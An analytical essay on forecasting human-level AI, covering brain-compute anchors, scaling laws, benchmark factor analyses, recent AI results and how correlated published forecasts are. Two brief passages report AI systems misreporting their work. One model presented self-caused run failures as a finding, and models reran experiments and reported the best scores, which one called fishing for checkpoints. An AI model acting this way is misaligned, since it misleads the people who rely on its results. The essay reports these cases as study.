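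The size of the genome limits how much of the brain's design evolution could specify. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, and the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if the whole genome described the brain, there would be only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. The genome can therefore contain only general rules for building a brain, and the rest has to come from development and experience.

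Critics of the genome argument reply that the complexity missing from the genome comes from the environment. That seems right, but it matters less because machines can learn from the same world, or from what people have written about it. The more serious weakness of the argument is that a short design can still be hard to find, just as a ten-character password may take too long to guess.

Variation in human ability is better evidence that intelligence can go beyond the human level than it is evidence about how hard that level is to reach. John von Neumann had the same basic kind of brain as an average person, yet their abilities differed enormously. Stimulants sometimes improve thinking, and in rare cases people have gained abilities after a brain injury. If the human brain were close to the best possible design, such crude changes would almost always do harm. But evolution had a long time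 to select any purely beneficial change, so many of these gains probably have drawbacks elsewhere, such as in energy use or sleep. Machines could often tolerate those drawbacks.

### How much computing does a brain do?

The best-known estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods, two of which gave several estimates:

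| Method | Estimate for the whole brain, in FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Model the signals between neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from the retina, assuming it detects edges and motion | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Scale up from neural network models of the retina | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Scale up from the visual cortex | 10¹³–3×10¹⁷ |
| Limit set by the brain's 20 watts of power | About 7×10²¹ at most, if its operations resemble a computer's |
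| Compare its communication capacity with computers' | From 10¹⁴ or less to 3×10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith gave most weight to the first method. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Modelling what makes each neuron fire adds an amount in the same range. He assumed that learning also fits within this range, and that slower chemical signals add little because they are less precise or less common.

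The visual cortex estimate shows how much guesswork the other methods involve. An image classifier running ten times a second needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith assumed that matching a person at the same task would take 100 times as much, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. He called these two assumptions "very made-up". Together they give an estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain.

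He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are estimates of what would be enough, so the true minimum could be lower. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

Later estimates have not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and says estimates in the literature range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gets about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ with one method and 6×10¹⁸ with another. The first method assumes every neuron fires at its maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues give typical rates of 0.5 to 4. At one firing a second, the same formula yields 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, close to Carlsmith's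 figure.

Some of the apparent agreement around 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ arises because three other estimates draw on Carlsmith's report, and a mistake in it would affect all three. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his figure of 10¹⁵ unchanged. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, starts from that figure and adds one to two orders of magnitude because machines may be less efficient than brains. Cotra also used his analysis and centred her estimate for a transformative model on 10¹⁶.

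Copying a brain is a different problem from matching its abilities. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOPS for emulation at three levels of detail, taken from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose workshop participants considered those levels the most plausible. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", since nobody knows which biological details matter. The largest simulation they describe had 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, and ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain. They consider memory and the links between chips a bigger obstacle than arithmetic for simulations on this scale.

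### Which estimates change together?

Carlsmith's figure affects some anchors more than others. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, one part of her report on transformative AI (TAI), calculates the training requirement of the neural network anchor as:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F, the compute the model uses per second of experience, comes from the brain estimate. H is the horizon length, and K × P^α is the number of training examples for a model with P parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Cotra assumes that P is about F/30, so raising the brain estimate tenfold raises both F and P tenfold. The requirement then rises 100-fold if α is 1, or 63-fold if α is 0.8.

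The table shows what happens to MTAIR's anchors and pathways if the brain estimate rises tenfold, or if evolution needed luck, represented by a factor of 1,000.

| Anchor or pathway | Compute if the brain estimate is 10 times higher | If evolution was lucky |
|---|---|---|
| Human-lifetime anchor | 10 times | No change |
| Genome anchor | 10 times | No change |
| Neural network anchor | 63 times (α = 0.8) | No change |
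| Evolution anchor | 10 times, or less if simulating the surroundings is costly | 1,000 times |
| Extrapolated test scores | No direct change | No change |
| Current deep learning | Rises with the weighted mix of anchors | Rises with the weight on evolution; good training data may be harder to find |
| Deep learning with symbolic AI | Follows deep learning | Follows deep learning |
| Evolutionary search | Same as the evolution anchor | 1,000 times; suitable environments may be harder to find |
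| Cognitive science, brain-like designs | 10 times | No change |
| Brain emulation | Rises if finer biological detail turns out to matter | No change |

The luck factor does not affect emulation, because emulation copies a brain that already exists. But almost every pathway depends on the brain estimate, as do Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for running costs and one version of Davidson's base rate.

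How much the brain estimate changes forecast dates depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grows fivefold a year, and ignoring better algorithms, a tenfold higher brain estimate delays the lifetime anchor's date by 1.4 years and the neural network anchor's by 2.6 years. If budgets stay flat and chips improve 1.49-fold a year, the delays are 5.8 and 10.4 years. So the brain estimate is a much bigger crux for people who expect spending on compute to level off.

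Sharing a brain estimate also makes the anchors less independent than they look. Suppose the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and each of these two anchors also has independent errors with a standard deviation of two orders. The anchors' total errors then have a correlation of 0.20, and the two anchors count as about 1.7 independent estimates.

### Do these facts still matter?

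In 2020, nobody could test a system anywhere near the human level, and the brain was a reasonable substitute. Forecasters can now test some of the biological anchors. Multiplying Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the number of seconds in eighteen years gives about 6×10²³ FLOP for a human childhood. Training Grok 4 took roughly 800 times as much, and the model still fell short of doing almost all human work. The simplest version of the lifetime anchor was therefore too low. Its supporters can answer that evolution gives newborn brains a large head start. But they cannot learn the size of that head start from biology, so they would have to estimate it from machines.

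Developers can also test directly, by training machines, whether they need years of feedback to learn work that takes years. The answer could move the neural network anchor far more than a tenfold correction to the brain estimate would. Cotra's median requirements for this anchor run from 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones. If a leading training run in late 2026 uses 4×10²⁷ FLOP, as the past trend implies, and algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, it is equivalent to about 3×10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is close to the short-horizon median and more than seven orders of magnitude below the long-horizon one.

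The cost of running AI has also become easier to measure. Forecasters who want to know whether AI will be cheaper than people can now compare the price of a task completed by AI with a person's wage for the same work, without a theory of how neurons work. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a single H100 chip already has enough computing power to match a human brain.

Biology still matters a good deal for brain emulation and for judging whether a hard step remains between today's systems and human-level intelligence. But machines are gaining abilities in a different order from our ancestors. Language came very late in human evolution but early in AI, while many physical skills that animals have had for hundreds of millions of years are still difficult for robots. The abilities machines still lack may have little in common with those that separate humans from apes, so even a settled account of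 hominin evolution would be weak evidence about how long human-level AI will take.

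## What has machine learning shown about the nature of intelligence?

Researchers can now use AI systems to test some beliefs about intelligence that forecasters used to draw from biology. Many forecasts assume that ability grows smoothly with compute, that it is general enough to measure on one scale, and that current methods can reach HLMI without another major idea. Extrapolating a trend in test scores to the human level requires all three.

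### Scaling laws and the bitter lesson

In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton described a pattern in seventy years of AI research that he called the bitter lesson. Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but programs that relied on search or learning did better once computers were fast enough. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and statistical learning later became the most successful approach in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton's lesson is about which methods work best in the long run, and he did not estimate how much ability a given amount of compute would produce.

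Scaling laws provide part of that estimate. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the size of the model, the data and the compute. A DeepMind team fitted a widely used version in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (pieces of words). E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. With the team's original constants, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is avoidable. Using ten times as much compute, with N and D increased by the same factor, cuts the avoidable loss to 0.17, and using a hundred times as much cuts it to 0.12. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable loss. A later reanalysis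 changed the constants but kept the form of the equation.

Loss is not the same as useful ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI), comes closer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, which assigns each model a capability c and each test a difficulty d on the same scale. The expected score then follows an S-curve, where a is the steepness of the test:

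score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A sudden jump on one benchmark is compatible with steady progress in capability. Going from 10% to 90% on a test takes 4.4/a points of capability, where a is the steepness of the test. If the best models gain one point a month, their scores climb from 10% to 90% in 11 months on a steep test (a = 0.4) and in 44 months on a shallow one (a = 0.1).

A steady rise in the index is only weak evidence that ability itself rises steadily. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step also depends on modelling assumptions. Stretching the upper end of the scale would make the same test results show an acceleration. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by predicting something with a natural unit, such as hours of work or the share of tasks that machines can do.

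### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Scaling laws describe what happens when developers apply more resources to a fixed method. The older curves for pretraining don't cover reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, which gave developers new ways to use compute. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it reported that mathematics scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning and for reasoning.

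Better training can also replace longer reasoning. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A forecaster who had extended the older model's curve would have overestimated the computing time needed to score 70%.

The evidence has narrowed the first belief but not settled it. For a fixed method, loss falls predictably as compute increases, and ability has so far kept increasing with compute too. But the rate can change when developers find a new way to use compute, and both pretraining loss and time horizons have recently improved faster than their earlier trends implied. Scaling laws therefore give good reason to expect further progress, but they are poor at predicting how fast it will be several years ahead.

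### Chollet's objections

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet argued against general intelligence. He drew partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. In his view, intelligence exists only relative to particular kinds of problem. The human brain is specialised for human life, and Chollet doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days in the sea. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from their civilisation's tools and accumulated knowledge, which no single mind could quickly surpass.

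Yudkowsky replied the same year that the theorem averages over possible worlds that are almost all random noise. The actual world is full of regularities, and a mind good at finding them has an advantage on nearly every problem people care about. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, learned to build rockets, even though they evolved to live in small foraging groups. Yudkowsky seems right about the theorem, but his reply doesn't show how far one ability explains success at different kinds of work, and forecasts depend on that.

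Two years later Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, turned the objection into a way of measuring. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, since nobody is born knowing the game, so their skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill is not, because its developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a system that reaches a given skill on a task, his measure is roughly:

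difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

He averaged this over a chosen range of tasks. If two systems start with almost no knowledge and reach the same skill, one after a thousand examples and the other after a million, the first is, by his measure, a thousand times as intelligent on that task.

This version is more moderate than the 2017 essay. Chollet argued that intelligence can be general within some range of tasks. He rejected both the view that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs and the view that it is a blank slate that can learn anything. He built a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure general intelligence within the human range.

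Machines have since done very well on its successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests interactive reasoning. The software company MindStudio says that Astra used an adapter and that OpenAI's chart compared its score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The team behind the benchmark called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

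Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a high score is hard to interpret without knowing what the model was trained on. Astra may have become efficient at learning new rules, or OpenAI may have trained it on many similar games. Outsiders don't know enough about its training to calculate its efficiency.

### Do the scores share one factor?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79).

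Researchers use factor analysis and similar methods to estimate how many hidden quantities could produce such correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews several attempts, including the first two in the table below. Newer attempts include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

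| Analysis | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 models | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 models | A general factor with about 66% of the variance, plus a narrower one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | One factor with 90% |
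| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | One component with about half, and a second of borderline significance |

The percentages depend on which models and tests the researchers included. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to changing populations of models and benchmark sets that cover too few kinds of task. Still, every analysis since 2024 has found one dominant factor.

A dominant factor can arise without a single underlying ability. Suppose two abilities are unrelated except that developers improve both by 10 points a year. Each model's two scores also vary independently around the trend, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If developers release models at a steady rate for three years, the trend contributes a variance of 75 to each score and the independent variation contributes 16. The correlation is then 75/91, or 0.82, which happens to equal the average correlation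 in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Among models released on the same day, the correlation would be zero.

Epoch AI distinguishes "deep" from "contingent" generality. If generality is deep, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves performance on all of them. If generality is contingent, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities.

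Epoch AI's second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it tend to do well on agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps, and worse in vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

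Newer models show similar differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 on a mathematics version of Epoch AI's index but 164 on the software version, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

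While spending grows quickly, the two worlds look almost the same, because developers can afford to work on everything. They would look different if spending levelled off. A company with a fixed budget could improve its models at thousands of tasks by improving one ability in a deep world, but would have to choose which tasks to improve in a contingent one. Forecasters who believe in contingent generality should therefore expect a slowdown in investment to delay HLMI by more than its effect on compute alone would.

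### Uneven abilities

A single scale of ability works less well for comparing models with people. Most people solve nearly all of some visual puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the reverse. A single score for each can't rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues measured how uneven the abilities of AI models are in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They took ten broad abilities from the leading theory of human cognition, weighted each at 10%, and scored models against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full or nearly full marks for mathematics, reading and writing, and general knowledge, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues regarded very long inputs as a workaround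 for the missing memory, not a substitute.

A straight line through the two total scores reaches 100% in early 2029. A straight line through the memory scores never does, because GPT-4 and the later model both scored zero. Many jobs that HLMI would have to do require remembering what happened last month. How late a forecast based on memory should be depends on whether developers can add memory as a separate component or need to rethink how models learn.

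Vision is another weak area. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 problems that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%, and Fable 5 scored 3.5% despite its strength in reasoning and coding. The models solved largely different problems, which suggests that they don't differ mainly in their level of one visual skill.

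*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measures how consistently models answer 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models got 96–98% right on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted only if a model answered it correctly on repeated tries and in closely related versions. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because its makers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong.

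Models show other weaknesses when they do real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and graded the results by the same standards as employees' work. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

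In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index. The choice of tasks again involved some selection, since Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task from the earlier round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. But the 17-point gap suggests that the index does not measure something important for work.

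On the second belief, the evidence has established that a single scale is good enough to rank language models and follow their progress. The evidence counts against using that scale to judge how close they are to HLMI, which depends on their weakest important abilities.

### Are current methods enough?

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists confirmed the computer-checked version of OpenAI's proof of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Later in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a draft of the proof in ordinary prose was more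 than 250,000 pages long.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only recombine what people have already written. They also count against an argument that Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning, made in 2023. If a model has a fixed chance e of making an irreparable mistake with each word, the chance that n words are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ, which soon becomes tiny as n grows. At 500 words a page, the Riemann draft has about 125 million words. With one irreparable mistake per million words, the chance of completing it correctly would be about 1 in 10⁵⁴, so the system must have been able to find and repair its mistakes.

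AI systems have done less well at AI research itself. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that probably knew the human technique from their training data still failed to match it, so coming up with the right idea was not the only difficulty.

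This is a hard comparison for the models, because Owen and Bye chose a human project that had succeeded. They didn't measure how often a human team with the same resources would invent something equally good. The models were also older than the best ones now available. The test is still evidence that skill at mathematics does not carry over fully to AI research.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. A proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so a system can make thousands of attempts without accepting a wrong one. Scores from training runs vary randomly. If a technique has no effect and scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than average. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported the better scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

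Sceptics disagree about what current AI systems lack. LeCun thinks machines need a model of the world that predicts the consequences of actions, and that they cannot get one mainly from text. Sutton said in a 2025 interview that language models are a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from experience. Reinforcement learning partly answers Sutton's objection by letting models practise during training, but they may still learn little that lasts from their work afterwards.

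The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules. In 2025 he cited language models' use of programming tools as support for his view. By that standard, a language model working with a proof checker is already a hybrid, and its success is as much evidence for his view as for the view that scale is enough. In MTAIR's terms, the proofs could count towards either the deep-learning pathway or the pathway that adds symbolic AI. How they are classified hardly affects the date of HLMI, because developers already combine the two methods.

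At the other extreme, the newsletter Latent Space reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results on Epoch AI's office work, at least if AGI means something close to HLMI.

The evidence leaves the third belief open. It has become much more likely that current methods are enough for work with quick and reliable feedback. Work that depends on judgment, noisy experiments or lasting memory may still require a new idea, or improving current methods may be enough.

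### Which forecasts have to change together?

A forecaster who changes their mind about one of these beliefs has to revise several methods at once:

| Method | If ability does not rise smoothly | If abilities are largely separate | If another idea is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning pathway | Extrapolated test scores deserve less weight | Human-level scores on current tests may not amount to HLMI | Later under every anchor |
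| Trends in test scores or time horizons | Past rates are a poor guide | The slowest important ability sets the date | Trends flatten before the human level |
| Models of automated research | Automation may stall or jump | Skill at coding may not spread to choosing experiments | Research speeds up mainly where results are easy to check |
| Base rate in calendar years | No change | No change | No change, unless it alters the choice of past cases |
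| Brain emulation | No change | No change | No change |

Suppose a missing idea would delay both a compute-based forecast and an extrapolated trend by twenty years. If the proofs raise someone's probability that current methods are enough from 50% to 80%, the average date from each method moves six years earlier. Both dates move because of the same judgment about what the proofs imply, so the two shifts are not independent evidence for an earlier date.

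## Have published forecasts moved together, and have they been wrong together?

Since 2020 most published forecasts of human-level AI have moved earlier, some by decades. The dates in the table come from surveys of AI researchers, the forecasting platform Metaculus, Ajeya Cotra, and two members of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The project revises its dates several times a year. Its most recent revisions are *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), an August update, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from November.

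| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median date (when forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
| AI researchers | Machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus | General AI, by criteria easier than many definitions | About 2070 (2020), about 2033 (early 2026) |
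| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2052 (model, 2020), 2040 (own forecast, 2022) |
| Kokotajlo | AI that a company would sooner keep than its human programmers | Late 2029 (December 2025), mid 2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | The same | Early 2032 (December 2025), mid 2030 (April 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | End of 2028 (August 2026), 2027 (November 2026) |

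The surveys' 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The wording of the question had an even larger effect. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Both figures are earlier than the 2022 result, so the question's wording does not explain the shift.

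Dates for particular tasks moved much less. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the median date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. Respondents expected most tasks within ten years, which left less room for large changes. Still, they seem to have revised a general belief about AI more than their views of what it would soon be able to do. As of early 2026, the 2023 survey was the newest large one, so this series doesn't cover how researchers reacted to reasoning models or coding agents.

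Some revisions were towards later dates. The Metaculus forecast was 2041 in February 2023 and 2031 a year later, but about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo moved his date for general AI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, before moving it earlier again. His recent dates differ slightly in meaning from his earlier ones, because since August the AI Futures Project has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. On that assumption, Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, their closest milestone to HLMI, will arrive before 2028.

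### How independent are the forecasts?

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. They rate the shift as highly robust but give specific dates a low rating.

Forecasts from compute models moved earlier because compute and algorithms improved faster than the models' developers had assumed. Survey respondents were probably reacting to what chatbots could do. These observations overlap, because chatbots had improved largely through developers' use of more compute and better algorithms, though in principle one could have changed without the other.

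Many forecasts also depend on one another. Cotra's 2040 forecast came from an updated version of the model that gave 2052. Metaculus users can usually see the community's combined forecast before making their own. The AI Futures Project gives only a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expect automated research soon, because many other researchers expect it later. Sarma and colleagues support their case with an "independent" European assessment, which concluded that general AI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. That assessment reviewed the same evidence and had the same publisher, RAND.

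Even models that start from different evidence can share an assumption. Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) estimated, without reference to the brain, how much compute a language model would need to write scientific papers indistinguishable from a scientist's. Its median was 2033, nineteen years earlier than the median from Cotra's model. The two models differ on how much compute is required, but both assume that neural networks will keep gaining ability with more compute until they reach that amount. If those gains stopped sooner, both forecasts would be too early.

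Forecasters who read each other can also start an information cascade, in which people give so much weight to earlier opinions that their own evidence has little effect on what they publish. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have private estimates of 2040, 2060 and 2060, and they publish in that order. Ann publishes 2040. Ben averages his estimate with hers and publishes 2050. Cara averages hers with the mean of the two published dates and publishes 2052 or 2053. The published dates span about 12 years instead of 20, so the three seem to agree more than their evidence does. The average published date is also nearly six years earlier than the average private estimate, because Ann's estimate gets 62.5% of the weight. If the private estimates were independent and equally good, the three published dates carry about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

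In this example, Ben and Cara behave sensibly, because Ann's estimate is evidence. But a reader would be wrong to treat the three dates as independent estimates. With real forecasts, it is hard to know how much each date was influenced by other forecasts, because people seldom publish what they believed before they read anyone else's.

### Three methods in one model

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates, and somewhat more confidence in them, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had previously used only time horizons to estimate when AI would automate coding. In this update they added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers.

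Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer "independently", and took this as a reason for more confidence. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied, which protects against deliberately choosing numbers that agree. But each method only sets how capable AI must be to automate coding, and the same model then projects when AI will reach that level, so an error in that projection would affect all three.

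Some of the inputs also came from the same people. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift needed for automated coding at 20. The method extrapolates uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19, or double 4.2 times. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would put automated coding in late 2027. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, which moves the date to spring 2028. Deferring was reasonable, but it made his forecast less independent of Lifland's. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at some results before choosing his inputs.

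Three months later, METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, agreement between the three methods had offered little protection against error, because all three used the model that contained the mistake.

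In November they responded with several simpler calculations, which mostly put the replacement of human researchers between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Because several of the calculations extend Anthropic's figures or METR's estimate of the company's progress, their agreement is weak evidence that the same pace will continue or that it applies to other developers.

### When forecasts change the outcome

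Spending on AI is another common cause, since forecasts of early arrival attract money that buys more compute. The forecasts may still be right. Sarma and colleagues compare them with Moore's law, which the chip industry turned into a roadmap. Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it.

Forecasts of HLMI can be only partly self-fulfilling. Investors who expect HLMI by 2033 can make compute grow faster, which would prove forecasters who projected fast growth right. But investment cannot make a given amount of compute sufficient for HLMI. If current methods lack something important, the projection of compute growth will be right but the predicted date for HLMI will still be too early. Growing investment is therefore better evidence for a model's projection of available compute than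 for its estimate of how much compute HLMI requires.

### Did everyone just read the same news?

Forecasts also move together when everyone responds correctly to the same event, which is different from an information cascade. GPT-4, for example, was real evidence about what machines could do. A forecaster who had kept the same date in 2023 merely to stay independent of the others would have been ignoring that evidence.

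The pattern of revisions hints at which explanation is better. Someone who expects to forecast 2040 next year should forecast 2040 now, so the next revision of a good forecast should be hard to predict. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that people are reacting too slowly to news. Most dates in the table moved earlier. In the surveys, nearly all of the change in the HLMI date came between 2022 and 2023, so one large surprise could explain it. Metaculus fits slow reaction better, because its date moved about 29 years earlier between 2020 and February 2023 and another ten years earlier the following year. Kokotajlo's date has moved in both directions, which looks more like a full response to each piece of news, or perhaps an overreaction.

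November's revision could be a sound update or a shared mistake. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every forecaster now expects AI to replace human researchers in 2027, and METR's report was the biggest single reason. They were right to move together if AI assistance caused most of the speed-up, but they all made the same mistake if much of it came from Anthropic catching up on reinforcement learning. Only later results can show which, because the forecasters would agree in either case.

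### How resolved forecasts turned out

Nobody can score forecasts of HLMI yet, but some forecasts of AI progress have resolved. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts on the subject in question, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened on the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. On AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

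| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI every time, superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, the probability of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But faster progress in language models would raise all the scores at once. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the probability of all four could be as high as 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the experts'.

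The four results favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1 if they are counted separately, but by less than 4 to 1 if they are counted as one surprise. The second figure is probably more accurate, since three of the four concern mathematics or exams and the same models did well on all of them.

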